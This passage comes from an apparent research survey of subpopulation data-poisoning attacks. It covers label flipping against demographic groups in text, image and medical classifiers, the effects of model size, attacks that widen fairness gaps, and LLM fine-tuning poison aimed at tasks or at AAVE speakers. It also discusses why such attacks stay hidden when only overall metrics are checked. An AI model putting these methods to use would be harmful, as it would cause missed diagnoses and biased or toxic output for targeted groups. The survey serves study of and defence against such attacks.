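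Model size mattered most at intermediate values of α. The paper's most striking example is the group of non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists, which has 314 training members. At α = 2, BERT Tiny lost 2 points of accuracy on this group and BERT Medium lost 82. The test set is about half the size of the training set, so the group should have around 150 test comments, too many for chance to explain the gap. Even here, damage did not keep rising with model size. DistilBERT is larger than BERT Medium but can't have lost more accuracy, because 80 points was the largest difference between any two models on this group.

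The models differed by at most 22 points on toxic comments that mention Black people, a group with 3,111 members. Gupta and colleagues suggest that high-capacity models memorise some groups more readily than others. The labels may also contribute. Non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones in this dataset, and a model trained on such data often misses many toxic comments before any attack, which leaves less accuracy to lose. The five smallest usable groups in CivilComments all consist of toxic comments, so low starting accuracy could explain some of their apparent resistance.

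Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that attacks on small attribute groups appear infeasible is too broad. For a group of 40 members with α = 2, their attacker flips only about 27 labels, and could never flip more than 40. Jagielski and colleagues added points instead and heavily damaged some groups in the Adult dataset with fewer than 100 members. Small groups may resist only label flipping, or only attacks on attributes that are hard for the model to recognise.

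### Why group size mattered here and not in 2023

Rose and colleagues found that a group's size does not predict how hard it is to poison, while Gupta and colleagues found that poisoning harms larger groups more. Both can be true, because a fixed poisoning ratio gives a larger group more poisoned samples.

| CivilComments group, non-toxic comments | Training members | Labels flipped at α = 2 | Share of the whole training set | Average target damage |
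|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions Buddhists | 314 | 209 | 0.08% | 48 points |
| Mentions "other religions" | 5,541 | 3,694 | 1.4% | 79 points |

The 2023 difficulty measure is instead the number of poison points needed to make the model misclassify half of the group. If 250 points were enough for either group, the two would be equally difficult by that measure. But at α = 2, the smaller group would get too little poison and the larger would get nearly 15 times the amount needed.

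The smaller group was more vulnerable per flipped label, losing about 0.23 points of accuracy for each flip compared with about 0.02 for the larger group. The larger group had probably received much more poison than the attack needed, so these averages don't show the effect of the first few hundred flips. Giving both groups the same number of flips would settle which is more vulnerable, but the 2024 experiments always scaled the number of flips to the group's size.

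The two groups in the table also probably overlap. Judging by its size and the sizes of the groups for individual religions, "other religions" appears to be an umbrella category that includes most of the Buddhist comments. An attacker who wants to harm Buddhists could therefore poison the broader group, but this would require many more flips and also cause errors on comments about other faiths.

Poisoning a very large group is only loosely a subpopulation attack. The largest CelebA group (young, dark hair, dark skin, no beard, slim) has 60,026 members, or 37% of the training set. At α = 2, the attacker flips about 40,000 labels, a quarter of the labels in the dataset. An attack of that size is bound to affect models of any capacity, and a developer would have a good chance of noticing it. The paper gives no figures for collateral damage, so it doesn't show how well the models still worked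 for people outside the group.

The amount of poison explains how both findings can be true, but it may not account for the whole difference between them, because the studies differ in other ways too. Rose and colleagues attacked linear models and used a stronger attack than label flipping.

### Explicit and implicit attributes

Damage also varied between datasets. For groups making up about 3% of the training data, the largest model's target damage reached about 80 points on Adult, 35 on CivilComments and 25 on CelebA. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the damage depends on how explicit the group's attributes are in the input. In Adult, gender and education are columns in the table. In CivilComments, a group often corresponds to a few words in the text, such as "Buddhist" or "Buddhism". In CelebA, the model has to infer age or hair colour from pixels, and it may not represent these separately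 from the rest of the photograph.

The conjecture fits the earlier example with 1,000 similar outsiders. The model can learn a separate answer for the group if the attribute is explicit, but if it is implicit, correctly labelled examples outside the group outweigh the wrong labels. The conjecture would also help explain why clusters from a network's last layer were so vulnerable in 2021. Such clusters are explicit to the model because they come directly from the features it bases its answers on.

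The evidence for this is thin, though, because the three datasets also differ in task, architecture, pretraining and number of examples (3% is 977 records in Adult but 8,071 comments in CivilComments). The figures are also hard to interpret. CelebA has no group near 3% (the closest are 2.1% and 4.2%), and the "other religions" group, at 2.1% of CivilComments, lost 79 points on average, more than twice the loss for groups of about 3%. A better test would use one dataset and vary how easy the same attribute is to detect, for example by giving a face classifier each person's age as an extra input.

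Gupta and colleagues didn't test cluster groups, so their experiments can't show whether clusters keep their advantage as models grow. That advantage might shrink if larger networks represent named attributes more clearly, because an attribute group would behave more like a cluster. It might stay the same if larger networks separate both kinds of group equally well.

### Model size in other poisoning studies

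Most other research on model size concerns language models and different kinds of attack. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. Larger models generally learned the unwanted behaviour faster. The trend was statistically significant for harmful answers and political bias, but not for a backdoor that produced insecure code. In the Gemma-2 family, larger models appeared less vulnerable. The political bias test comes closest to targeting an attribute group, because the poison consisted of hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden and the test used new questions about him.

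Two papers also found that attacks were more effective in larger models. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) tested backdoors in models that write chip-design code. The average success rate rose from 78.6% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 94.2% in one with 14 billion. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tried to make Gemma-3 models favour each of 30 public figures, and the attack had an effect for more of them in the 27-billion-parameter model than in the two smaller ones.

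The trend weakens when the training set grows along with the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on an amount of text proportional to its size. In every model, 250 poisoned documents installed a backdoor that triggered gibberish, with about equal strength at every size. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model therefore looks far more vulnerable than the smallest if the attack is measured as a percentage of training text, but no more vulnerable if it is measured by the number of documents. The dispute over group size depended on the same choice of measure.

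Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues kept the percentage of poisoned text fixed instead in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). Their poison taught models to prefer one company to a rival, such as Boeing to Airbus. When it made up 0.001% of the training text, the preference rose by 3.0 points in a model with 65 million parameters and by 11.2 points in one with 1.3 billion. At 0.1%, the preference rose by about 19 points in both.

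The larger model had also read 20 times as much poison, because its training text was 20 times as long. Pairing models that read similar amounts removes most of the apparent effect of size. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Parameters | Poison rate | Poison tokens, approximately | Rise in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
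| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |

Graf and colleagues then trained the models on clean examples of helpful answers, which reversed the trend. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect of the heaviest poisoning, and the largest kept about 14%.

The poison rate can also determine which model suffers more. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predict clean text after training on a share ε of corrupted text. The relative loss of quality approximately followed

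$$\Delta = C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

and both C and a were higher for larger models. A higher C means more damage, but a higher a means less, because ε is below 1. Suppose that a larger model has twice the C of a smaller one, and that a rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The larger model then suffers more when ε is above roughly 0.1%, and less below it.

These results support the trend Gupta and colleagues found when they compared models of different sizes trained on the same poisoned data. In practice, the developer of a larger model often collects more data too. With ten times as many comments, the group of 314 would have about 3,140 members, and the same 209 wrong labels would affect only 7% of them.

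A fixed number of wrong labels will probably do less harm to a named group as the dataset grows, unless the larger model's greater capacity makes up for it, because the extra clean data includes more correctly labeled members of the group, and these contradict the poison. The backdoor experiments suggest that diluting the poison with clean data hardly matters, but a backdoor's trigger almost never occurs in clean text, so the extra text does not contradict the poison.

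## Patients and protected groups: attacks whose goals are stated as attributes

Medical researchers have studied attacks with plausible goals, such as making a model miss disease in women or in children. These goals are more plausible than targeting young, slim, dark-haired people without beards, which few attackers would have a reason to do, although Gupta and colleagues chose attribute groups for realism.

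### Missed pneumonia in chest X-rays

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and poisoned them against one group of patients at a time. They used 26,684 X-rays from a public Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) competition, about 18,500 of them for training. The 17 target groups were the two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations of sex and age.

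The attacker changes the labels on a share r of the group's pneumonia images to "no finding". Kulkarni and colleagues set r to 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. They also flipped labels in the validation data, which a developer uses to monitor training, but left the test labels correct.

The share r differs from the poisoning ratio α because it counts only images with pneumonia. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 images, 200 of which show pneumonia, r = 50% produces 100 wrong labels, or an α of about 0.11, and r = 100% produces an α of only 0.25. All the wrong labels train the model to classify sick patients as healthy, so the errors harm the people the attacker is targeting. On the census records, some of the errors counted as damage would have helped the targeted people.

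The main outcome is the false negative rate, the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model labels as not having it. For each group, Kulkarni and colleagues fitted a curve to the difference between the group's rate and the overall rate as r increased. They call the slope of this curve the group's vulnerability, ν. A positive ν means the group's false negative rate rises relative to the overall rate as poisoning increases. The table gives ν for the targeted group on the RSNA test images and on two outside collections.

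| Targeted group | RSNA | CheXpert | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Women | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Age 0–20 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| Age 20–40 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| Age 40–60 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Age 60–80 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |

The table omits patients over 80 because the training set had only about 224 images of them and the results lack statistical power. Kulkarni and colleagues report that the attack reduced performance for every group they targeted. Among the groups under 80 defined by both sex and age, ν was highest for males under 20 (3.16) and lowest for females under 20 (−0.18).

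These slopes are a poor measure of how many patients the model missed. When the attacker targeted women, ν was 3.91 for women and exactly −3.91 for men. When the attacker targeted men, it was 3.59 for men and −3.59 for women. The overall false negative rate is an average of the two sexes' rates, so if one sex is above it, the other must be below it. The fit would produce exactly opposite slopes if it depended only on whether each sex was above or below the overall rate. In that case, ν would measure how consistently poison pushes a group above that rate. This is a guess, but it would also explain why ν is only 0.89 for the over-80s, even though their false negative rate is very different from the overall one.

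The ranking by age is more reliable than the ranking by sex. When Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the attacks on two other network architectures, the under-20s again had the highest ν and people aged 40 to 60 the lowest. However, women had a lower ν than men on both architectures.

The effect of group size depends on how vulnerability is defined. Under two of the three definitions Kulkarni and colleagues tried, smaller groups tended to be more vulnerable, with rank correlations of −0.87 and −0.89 between vulnerability and size. Under the third, which they adopted, the correlation was 0.34 and not statistically significant. The negative correlations are probably partly an artifact of comparing each group with the overall rate, since a large group makes up much of that rate. The study therefore does little to settle whether large or small groups are easier to poison.

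### Harm to neighbouring groups

Kulkarni and colleagues describe the attacks as highly selective, but they also harmed other groups. When the attacker targeted people aged 60 to 80, ν was 1.74 for people aged 40 to 60, higher than the 0.94 measured when the younger group was itself the target. An attacker who targets one age band can therefore expect to harm the adjacent one too.

The clearest case is the under-20s. An attack on males under 20 gave a ν of 3.16 for them and 2.45 for females of the same age. By this measure, an attack on the females harmed only the males, with a ν of 1.99 for the males and −0.18 for the females. The network may distinguish the sexes poorly in young patients, whose X-rays differ less by sex than those of adults. The small number of training images (about 433 of females and 638 of males) could also have distorted the result.

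### What "undetectable" means

Kulkarni and colleagues call an attack undetectable if the group's performance drops and the model's overall performance does not. They did not test whether any defence could find the poison.

The attack on women caused damage that a common performance measure, the area under the curve (AUC), did not reveal. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Between r = 0 and r = 75%, the AUC for women did not change significantly, but their false negative rate rose significantly. Both can happen if the poison lowers the scores of all women. Sick women still score above healthy women about as often as before, but more sick women fall below the cut-off for a diagnosis.

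Even comparing false negative rates between groups can mislead. Before poisoning, the model missed a smaller share of under-20s than of patients overall. The under-20s' rate was still about 4 percentage points below the overall rate at r = 50%, but about 5 points above it at r = 75%. At some r in between, the two rates must have been roughly equal, and a developer comparing them would have seen no sign of a disparity. To notice the damage, the developer would need to know how well an unpoisoned model does on young patients.

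Failures on small groups are also easy to miss in an overall accuracy figure. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) shows that if a group makes up a share β of the data, failing on all of it lowers overall accuracy by at most β, assuming the attack causes no errors outside the group. In the paper's experiment on vehicle sounds, trucks made up about 3% of the data. Adding 48 wrong labels, 0.5% of the training set, made a model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

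Under-20s make up only 7.5% of the RSNA test images, which explains most of the attack's stealth for that group. Women make up 41%, so group size can't explain the result for them. If the model misses disease in more women, the overall false negative rate must rise unless the model also misses it in fewer men. Kulkarni and colleagues found no significant overall change, but with only five training runs per setting, they could easily have missed a real one.

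"Undetectable" therefore means that the attack gets past a developer who checks only overall figures. Sex and age are among the first attributes a hospital would think to check, or to use when listing groups to protect. But the check requires correct labels and each patient's sex and age, and many medical datasets lack demographic information.

### X-rays from other hospitals

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested the poisoned models on 191,023 X-rays from CheXpert and 230,711 from MIMIC, without changing any labels in those collections. For both sexes and for patients aged 60 to 80, ν was nearly as high as on the RSNA images, even though a model trained on one hospital's images often works less well on another's. That age group makes up 23% of RSNA but about 40% of the outside collections, so the same poison could affect a much larger share of patients there.

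The attack on the under-20s did not transfer to the outside images. Fewer than 1% of those images come from patients in this age group, and Kulkarni and colleagues say that neither collection includes children. These few patients are presumably 18 to 20 years old and hard for the network to distinguish from young adults.

The result for older patients also depends on the measure. For the false omission rate, the share of cleared patients who actually have pneumonia, ν for the attack on people aged 60 to 80 was 2.06 on RSNA, but −1.83 on CheXpert and −0.43 on MIMIC. This rate depends on how common the disease is in each collection, which may explain the change in sign. There is therefore good evidence that the damage carries over to other collections for groups defined by sex, but the evidence for age groups is mixed.

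### Removing sex and age from CT scans

Gupta and colleagues conjectured that an attribute is easier to target when it is explicit in the input. Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Medical AI*, tested what happens when a developer removes most of the information about an attribute. Vishwa Parekh worked on this study and the X-ray study.

Zheng and colleagues started with CT Foundation, a Google model that turns a three-dimensional scan into an embedding of 1,408 numbers. A hospital can train a small linear classifier on these embeddings to predict, for example, whether a patient will have lung cancer within a year. The team used scans from a US lung cancer screening trial, with 10,299 patients for training and 2,199 for testing. A linear classifier could also predict a patient's sex from the embeddings almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999.

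To remove this information, Zheng and colleagues trained three small networks together. An encoder compresses the embedding to 500 numbers, a decoder reconstructs the original from them, and an adversary uses them to predict the patient's sex and age. The encoder is trained to preserve what the decoder needs while making the adversary's predictions worse. Afterwards, the AUC for sex was 0.669, and the average error in predicting age had risen from 2.7 to 4.2 years. All the patients were between 55 and 74, so guessing the average age for everyone would also give an average error of about four years. The new embeddings therefore gave a linear classifier almost no information about age, but they still gave it some about sex.

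### Equalised odds and the result under attack

Studies of fairness measure the gap between groups instead of the damage to one group. A common measure is the equalised odds difference. Let S be 1 or 0 depending on a person's group, Y the correct yes-or-no label and Ŷ the model's prediction. The difference is

$$\max_{y\in\{0,1\}}\Big|\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,S=1]-\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,S=0]\Big|$$

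For y = 1, this compares the groups' true positive rates, the share of real cases the model finds. For y = 0, it compares their false positive rates, the share of healthy people the model wrongly flags. The equalised odds difference is the larger of the two gaps. Suppose a model finds 80% of cancers in men and 60% in women, and wrongly flags 10% of healthy men and 35% of healthy women. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.25, so the equalised odds difference is 0.25.

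Zheng and colleagues used a narrower measure, the equal opportunity difference, which compares only true positive rates and would be 0.20 in this example. Both measures are abbreviated EOD, so results from different papers are easy to confuse.

They poisoned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of one sex's cancer labels and left the other sex's alone. When they poisoned men's one-year labels, the gap rose to nearly 1 with the original embeddings but never exceeded 0.046 with the debiased ones. Attacks on women and on two-year labels showed the same pattern. This suggests that an attribute is hard to target if the representation doesn't encode it.

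A small gap doesn't mean that the model still works, though. Zheng and colleagues describe the attack as randomly flipping labels, which suggests that labels were flipped in both directions. Few people in a screening trial have cancer, so flipping all the men's labels would mark nearly every man as a cancer patient. Men account for 59% of the training scans, so most training labels would be "cancer". A classifier that couldn't distinguish the sexes would probably predict cancer for nearly everyone. It would find almost every cancer in both sexes, for a gap near zero, but wrongly flag almost every healthy patient. Zheng and colleagues report only the gap under poisoning, so we can't rule this out from their results.

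The gap near 1 may also be misleading, because with the original embeddings the same attack could make the classifier predict cancer for nearly all men and hardly any women. The model would then miss the women's cancers, although the attacker poisoned only the men's labels.

Removing an attribute can also remove useful information. Zheng and colleagues compressed the embeddings to different lengths and measured how well linear classifiers could predict sex and one-year cancer from the compressed versions.

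| Numbers kept | AUC for sex | AUC for cancer within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.524 | 0.572 |
| 100 | 0.581 | 0.732 |
| 500 | 0.669 | 0.897 |
| 700 | 0.691 | 0.952 |

With 10 numbers, the classifier could barely recognise either sex or cancer. Zheng and colleagues chose 500 as a compromise, and report that accuracy on one-year cancer stayed at 98.6%. That figure is weak evidence, since a model that never predicted cancer would probably score about as well. The slight rise in AUC they report on the test set is more convincing.

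### Testing the idea on other scans

The CT study covers attacks on one attribute in one dataset, but two other studies of wrong labels support its central idea. Both simulate hospitals that systematically misdiagnose one group, which produces the same kind of training data without an attacker.

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, explain the idea with a short formula. For an image x, label y and possible groups a,

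$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_a p(y\mid x,a)\,p(a\mid x)$$

The model's answer is an average of the answers that fit each group, weighted by how likely the image is to come from that group. If the image clearly shows the patient's group, that group's weight is close to 1 and the model can learn a separate answer for it. If the image reveals nothing about the group, the weights are the same for every patient, so the wrong labels do a little harm to all patients and comparing groups won't reveal it.

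To test this, they mislabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, in 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. They measured separability by training a second network to recognise the group. Its AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.986 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. Accuracy did not fall significantly for any group with an AUC below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy in the mislabelled group fell more as separability increased.

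The threshold of 0.9 may partly reflect the choice of datasets. All six combinations above it use chest X-rays from CheXpert and MIMIC, and all five below it use photographs of skin or the retina. The X-ray collections are very large, so even a small drop in accuracy can be statistically significant. Separability therefore varied along with image type and dataset size.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using a single dataset in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*. They trained networks to tell dense from less dense breast tissue in mammograms. They grouped patients either by scanner make, which a network could identify perfectly, or at random, so that a network couldn't identify the groups at all. In each experiment, they mislabelled 30% of one group's patients in the lower of the two dense categories. The table gives the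 share of dense images the model recognised.

| Group with wrong labels | Share of images | In that group, before → after | In the other two groups, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm scanners | 2.7% | 92.3% → 75.0% | 90.7% and 91.4% |
| GE scanners | 8.3% | 91.4% → 78.0% | 94.1% and 91.4% |
| Random third | 33% | 91.6% → 91.0% | 91.2% and 91.2% |

The random third contained roughly 13 times as many wrong labels as the Fujifilm group, yet it lost less than one point. This is the best evidence that it matters how easily the network can recognise a group. Scanner makes are an extreme case, though, and most demographic groups are harder to recognise.

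These results come from a model whose cut-off Stanley and colleagues set to give 10% false alarms on correctly labelled validation data. If some dense validation images are labelled "not dense", the model's correct answers on them count as false alarms, and the cut-off becomes too strict. With wrong validation labels, the share of dense images recognised fell to about 83% in all three random groups. When the wrong labels affected images from Hologic scanners, which supplied 89% of the dataset, the share recognised in that group fell to 51.8%, compared with 89.8% with correct validation labels. An attacker who can change the validation labels can therefore do a lot of damage even to a group that the network can't distinguish, but the damage will extend beyond that group.

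### Limits of removing the attribute

In the CT study, the embeddings were fixed before the poisoned training began. A developer who retrains the whole network has less protection, because the poison can teach the network to recognise the group. Jones and colleagues found that networks trained on mislabelled data encoded more information about the group when the images contained more of that information. They did not find this pattern in networks trained on correct labels. Checking whether a clean network encodes an attribute may therefore understate how easily an attacker could target a group defined by that attribute.

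Deleting a column from a table is weaker still, because other columns often reveal the same attribute. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, flipped the favourable labels of disadvantaged groups in five tabular and two medical datasets. Combining wrong labels with features that revealed the group made models far more unfair than having too few examples from that group.

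Debiasing can also do harm where it isn't needed. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, report that removing information about an attribute helped the disadvantaged group when the images revealed the attribute clearly, but made results substantially worse for both groups when they didn't. Debiasing is therefore most useful for the attributes that are easiest to target. A hospital would still have to know which attributes those are, and removing information about sex would not stop an attack on patients with a certain implant.

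### Attacks on the gap between groups

Some attackers might want a model to discriminate between two groups, whatever its error rate on either. This goal differs from that of a subpopulation attack, because helping one group widens the gap between them just as much as hurting the other.

Early work in this area aimed instead to lower a model's overall accuracy. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) attacked models trained to be fair. Such training keeps the equalised odds difference on the training data below a limit, so errors on a small group count for as much as errors on a large one. A few well-chosen points in the small group can then shift the whole model. On COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants used to predict reoffending, the strongest attack put most of its poison among Black defendants with the rarer label,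 the smallest group by race and outcome.

As a side effect, the attack widened the fairness gap on new data. For a model with a fairness limit of 0.01, the equalised odds difference on test data rose from 0.06 to 0.37 when the attacker added one poison point for every ten clean ones. The attacker only selected which real records to add and changed no labels. A model without the fairness limit went from 0.21 to 0.26 under an attack designed for ordinary models. The fairness limit made the model more vulnerable, and the attacked "fair" model was less fair than the ordinary one. Chang and colleagues had first removed hard-to-classify records from the clean data, so the effect on the full dataset may differ.

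The attack in *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) aims to create a gap between groups. It pushes the model to predict the positive outcome for everyone in the advantaged group and the negative outcome for everyone in the other, which gives an equalised odds difference of 1. The attack builds the poison in batches. Before each batch, it trains a surrogate model on the clean data and the poison so far. It then chooses a group, looks for members whom the surrogate does not yet classify as intended, and adds copies of them labelled with the intended outcome.

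To choose the group, the attack calculates a margin for each group s:

$$M_s=\Pr[S=s,\,Y=1]-\Pr[S=s,\,Y=0]$$

It calculates what |M₁ − M₀| would be after adding the batch to each group, and picks the group that gives the larger value. If the margins are computed from the training labels, however, the two values are always equal. Suppose the advantaged group has 300 positive and 200 negative records, and the other has 200 positive and 300 negative. Adding 100 positive records to the first group changes the difference from 200/1,000 to 300/1,100, and so does adding 100 negative records to the second. The rule can choose between the groups only if the margins come from the surrogate's predictions. Chan and Tong probably intend this, since they describe the choice as depending on the surrogate's output.

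The tests covered three datasets (German credit records, drug use and COMPAS) and four simple kinds of model, with gender as the attribute. With as many poison points as clean ones, the gap reached its maximum of 1 in four of the 12 settings. Two older attacks never reached 1. The increase in the gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.83.

The attack is much less stealthy than Chan and Tong suggest. It lowered accuracy by 4 to 42 percentage points, and by at least 18 points in all but one setting. A large loss is hard to avoid at the maximum gap, because a model that decides by gender alone predicts poorly. On the COMPAS training data, such a model would be right about 51% of the time. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would have to accept a smaller gap. With logistic regression on COMPAS, one of the older attacks raised the gap by 0.67 and lowered accuracy by 13 points, while the new one raised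 the gap by 0.77 and lowered accuracy by 28 points.

All these models also took gender as an input, which identified the target group exactly. The medical results suggest that the attack would be weaker on images that reveal gender less clearly, but Chan and Tong leave other kinds of data to future work.

A backdoor can avoid the loss of accuracy by widening the gap between groups only when a trigger is present. *Anchoring Bias* (2026) describes such an attack on models that process both images and text. On skin images without the trigger, accuracy stayed at about 96% and the gap stayed below 1.5 points, so a routine fairness check would have found little wrong.

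An attacker whose data has no annotations can train a small classifier to recognise the named group. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption for green cars.

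## Language models: targets defined by task, dialect or language

The language models in the film-review and CivilComments experiments output a class label, which the attacker could flip. A chatbot outputs text instead, and its developer fine-tunes it on pairs of prompts and good responses. An attacker can add pairs whose responses contain an insult, a false claim or a brand name.

The attacker therefore makes two separate choices: which prompts to attack, and what the model should write in reply. A filter function F still describes the first choice. For the second, let C(r) be 1 if a response r contains what the attacker wants and 0 if it doesn't. With f as the clean model and g as the poisoned one, target damage becomes

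$$\Pr[\,C(g(x))=1 \mid F(x)=1\,]\;-\;\Pr[\,C(f(x))=1 \mid F(x)=1\,]$$

and collateral damage is the same difference for prompts with F(x) = 0. Studies of language models often report only the first term, under the name attack success rate. That figure also counts content that the clean model would have written anyway.

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, also separate the choice of prompts from the choice of inserted content. An attacker can pick prompts by keyword, such as all prompts that contain a certain name, or by concept, such as all prompts about politics. The inserted content can be a fixed word or anything that fits a description. They use the term "identity trigger" for attacks that leave the user's prompt unchanged, which covers subpopulation attacks. Keywords and named concepts both define groups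 by attribute. A rule based on clusters would also fit the scheme, but it isn't among the examples they use to define it.

### Tasks as target groups

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) defines a target group as all requests for a particular task, such as writing a poem from a title. The team chose its groups in advance by taking three writing tasks from a public collection. One member, Oprea, is a co-inventor of the subpopulation attack. A user who asks the poisoned model for a poem sets off the attack without any special trigger.

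The inserted content was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. In fixed mode, every poisoned response contained the same string, such as "1997" or "Guatemala". In category mode, each response could contain any entry from a list, such as the countries of Central America. The prompts under attack were the same in both modes.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 10 poisoned examples from the target task and 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 other tasks. They then tested each model on 500 new prompts from the target task and 500 prompts from 50 unrelated tasks.

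For poems, the content appeared in 38.8% of responses, averaged over the 12 models and 16 versions of the attack. With the most successful version for each model, the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models and reached a maximum of 91.5%. On the unrelated tasks, the content appeared in 0.47% of responses on average. Sun and colleagues summarise this as leakage below 0.5%, but two models averaged between 1.3% and 1.4%, and the highest single rate was 6.6%. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point, so a developer who checked only those would have noticed nothing unusual.

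Which mode worked better depended on the content. When each poisoned response mentioned the content five times, category mode succeeded 77.9% of the time for years, compared with 64.5% for fixed mode. For people's names, category mode succeeded 12.7% of the time and fixed mode 50.4%. The models had learned "mention a year" as a general rule. The poison contained seven different years, but the models wrote 39 different ones on average, and 82% of the entries they produced had never appeared in the poison. With names, they mostly repeated the two or three they had seen. A subpopulation attack needs the same kind of generalisation across inputs, from a few prompts to the rest of the group, but these experiments varied only the output.

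The success rates probably include some mentions that the poison did not cause. One of the fixed strings was "birds", which a clean model might well put in a poem. Sun and colleagues report that the clean models never mentioned the inserted words on the unrelated tasks, but target damage should be measured against how often the clean models mention them in poems.

### Why poems were the easiest target

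The headline figures all come from poems. The other two tasks were harder to poison.

| Target task | Average length of the user's input | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Write a poem from a title | 3 words | 38.8% |
| Expand a short summary of an event into a story | 35 words | 22.0% |
| Write a story that uses given facts | 56 words | 12.3% |

Sun and colleagues suggest that a longer input leaves the model less freedom in what it writes. This is plausible, but three tasks are too few to separate the effect of input length from that of their other differences. Longer responses were also harder to poison. With a single mention of a fixed string, the success rate fell from 33.7% for 100-word responses to 11.4% for 1,000-word ones.

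The design favours the attacker on all three tasks because the 1,000 ordinary examples include none from the target task. When the target is poetry, for example, every poem in the fine-tuning data is poisoned. The poisoning ratio α is therefore undefined (ten poisoned examples divided by zero clean ones). In the classification experiments, the training data always included correctly labelled members of the target group, which worked against the poison. Ten poisoned poems would probably have a much weaker effect in a dataset that already held 500 ordinary ones, but the benchmark doesn't cover that case.

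The low leakage also depends on which tasks Sun and colleagues used to measure it. A model that sorts reviews is unlikely to mention Guatemala even if it is poisoned. A task more similar to the target, such as writing song lyrics from a title, would be a harder test. Rose and colleagues found that a group's neighbours largely determine how hard the group is to attack, and the same may hold for tasks.

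The attack's success depended heavily on how the developer trained the model. Nearly all the results come from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training only a small set of added parameters. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when training changed every parameter. In the 2021 result on photographs, by contrast, retraining the whole network made the attack more damaging. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference between the two success rates to LoRA concentrating the poison's effect in a few parameters. They also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) ten times higher for LoRA, which could explain part of the gap.

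Model size had no significant effect across the whole benchmark, unlike in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues. The results within individual families are less clear. On poems, the average success rate rose from 30.1% in the smallest Qwen-2 model to 52.2% in the one with 14 billion parameters, then fell to 47.6% at 32 billion. In the Gemma-2 family, the larger model was slightly less vulnerable than the smaller one, as Bowen and colleagues had also found. Mixing families can hide an effect of size, because vulnerability differs as much between families as between sizes.

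### A dialect as the target group

A task describes what users want but reveals little about who they are. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, came closer to targeting people by attacking prompts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a group they named in advance. ChatGPT-4o wrote the poisoned examples, each of which paired an AAVE prompt with a toxic reply that matched one of ten stereotypes about Black Americans.

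They added between 4 and 200 of these examples to about 4,000 or 15,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned two Llama models with LoRA. They gave the models prompts in AAVE and the same prompts translated into Standard American English (SAE), and scored the replies with Detoxify, an automatic detector that gives higher scores to more toxic language.

| Poisoned examples | Ordinary examples, approximately | 1B model, AAVE | 1B model, SAE | 3B model, AAVE | 3B model, SAE |
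|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The dialect comparison is well designed because translating the prompts keeps their subject the same. In every poisoned run of both models, replies to AAVE were more toxic than replies to SAE. But the poisoning also affected replies to SAE. With 200 poisoned examples among 4,000, the smaller model's toxicity score for SAE rose from 0.3 to 11.5, nearly half its score for AAVE.

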